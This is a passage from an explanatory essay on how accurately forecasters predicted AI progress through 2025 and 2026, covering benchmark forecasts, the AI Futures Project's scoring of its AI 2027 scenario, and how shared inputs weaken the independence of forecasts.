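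These results mainly test AI's strongest skills, since a computer can check the answers in both mathematics and programming. Forecasters did better on wider economic effects. Most, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Together, the two results are consistent with AI's strongest skills improving faster than forecasters expected while its effect on most work stayed limited. But slow adoption could produce the same pattern, so the lack of a large economic effect doesn't show that AI's weak spots remain. Todd's other economic figures are mixed. People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Revenue was higher than the superforecasters predicted, but Todd's own revenue forecast now looks too high.

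Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with actual results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. The survey also covered OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, a skill at which AI was clearly weak. Forecasters predicted 60% and AI scored 72.6%, so AI improved in at least one weak area faster than they expected. But this weakness was well known and companies were working hard to fix it, so the result is a poor guide to weaknesses that no popular test measures.

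The AI Futures forecasters have also scored their own scenario, judging in August 2026 that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in the spring. This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, especially since its dates were earlier than the forecasters' own medians. When they published it, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. But the score averages very different things, including benchmark results, revenue and data centers. The scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was by then earning about $65 billion. Uplift, the measure closest to the argument about takeoff, lagged far behind the others. AI Futures Project says this is partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

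Three months later, after METR's assessment, the same forecasters put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months *ahead* of the scenario. Such a large change shows that no one had been able to measure that contribution well.

Some older forecasts don't account for unevenness. Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted when machines would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which he later revised to 2040. Since 2001, Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think these predictions have held up surprisingly well, though the dates for two of the three have not arrived yet.

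### How independent the forecasts are

Agreement among forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. The three trends come from different data, but he chose the inputs for all three himself, and someone who already expects a certain date may choose inputs that lead to it. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift extrapolation before he settled on his own inputs for uplift.

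The forecasters also use one another's estimates. Kokotajlo's figure for current uplift draws on a private estimate by Greenblatt, and his doubling time draws on the opinions of Greenblatt and Lifland. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to criticize the November update. In April, the AI Futures forecasters gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than they did. It makes sense to learn from well-informed people, but three forecasts that share inputs are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

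Most of the changes in forecasts in November followed from METR's assessment of one company, which was based largely on evidence the public cannot see. If METR overestimated the acceleration, everyone who relied on its assessment is wrong in the same direction. A similar assessment of another company would be much more informative than another forecast based on this one. OpenAI's survey is a start, though it comes from the company itself.

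Forecasters may soon have less independent evidence to work with. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to test on people. He feared that nobody would then be able to tell steady growth from the start of an explosion. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research were becoming harder to measure.
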